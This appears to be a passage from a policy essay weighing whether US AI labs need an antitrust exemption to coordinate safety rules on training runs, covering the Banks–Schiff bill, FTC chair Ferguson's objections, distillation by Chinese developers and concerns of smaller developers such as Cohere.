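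The bill has unusually broad support. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes endorsements from Google, the Heritage Foundation and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The senators presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese espionage, and their summary left out coordinated delays. Some supporters might be less enthusiastic about a rule that restricts how American labs train their models.

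The cybersecurity law is a rough guide to how long an exemption could take. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed a statutory exemption in December 2015, 20 months later. If the agencies issued similar guidance on AI this month and Congress moved at the same pace, the labs would have an exemption in August 2028.

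### Do the labs need an exemption?

When the Trump administration called the labs' request for an exemption "moat-digging", it was accusing them of trying to keep competitors out.

Ferguson had made a similar argument on September 15 (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He said that, in his personal opinion, everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Regulations can keep new competitors out, and an exemption would let the existing companies stop competing with each other.

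This objection is strong against a broad waiver but weaker against a rule that affects only training runs above $1 million and leaves every lab free to set its own prices and release dates. Congress could also avoid the combination that worries Ferguson by imposing the duty without granting an exemption. His vote to keep the old guidelines suggests he might accept new ones.

Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption is probably right for shared tests and incident reports. Miller, a practicing lawyer, also writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But a contract that limits training and imposes fines is a much bigger legal step, and a company's lawyers could reasonably refuse it even if they approved joint tests.

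The labs' caution about antitrust law is at least partly sincere. Chinese developers have been copying American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This takes business from American labs, so they have a strong commercial reason to resist it together. Yet Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation. The Forum represents companies that would benefit from clearer law, so his testimony isn't neutral, but their silence on distillation has hurt the labs themselves.

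Most of the Chamber's experts in November preferred agency guidance to an exemption. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can revise or withdraw guidance more easily. An expert who opposed any exemption wanted direct regulation of AI instead, arguing that the leading developers had shown they could not be trusted to put safety first. Only one was clearly open to an exemption, as an alternative to guidance, and feared that explicit coordination without either would start a slippery slope.

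Guidance would be the better choice if the labs only wanted to share tests or publish a common list of reserved decisions. It would be too weak for the contract in the example, because customers and states could sue as soon as the first fine showed that the agreement was binding. The labs would need a defense that holds in court, either under section 708 or under a new statute.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI developer Cohere, objects to rules that companies would make under a waiver. Smaller developers have good reason to worry. The five labs could require three senior researchers to authorize each run, which would be a minor burden for them but might occupy most of the senior staff at a small rival. If customers then refused to buy from developers that did not follow the rule, the rival would have to comply with a rule it had no part in writing. The Schiff and Banks amendment would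 make this harder to notice, because it would exempt the labs' notices to the attorney general from disclosure.

Congress could address much of Gomez's objection by requiring the labs to publish their rule, with any security details removed, and to let smaller developers comment before it took effect. The exemption could also expire after two years unless the labs showed that people still made the decisions the rule reserved for them.
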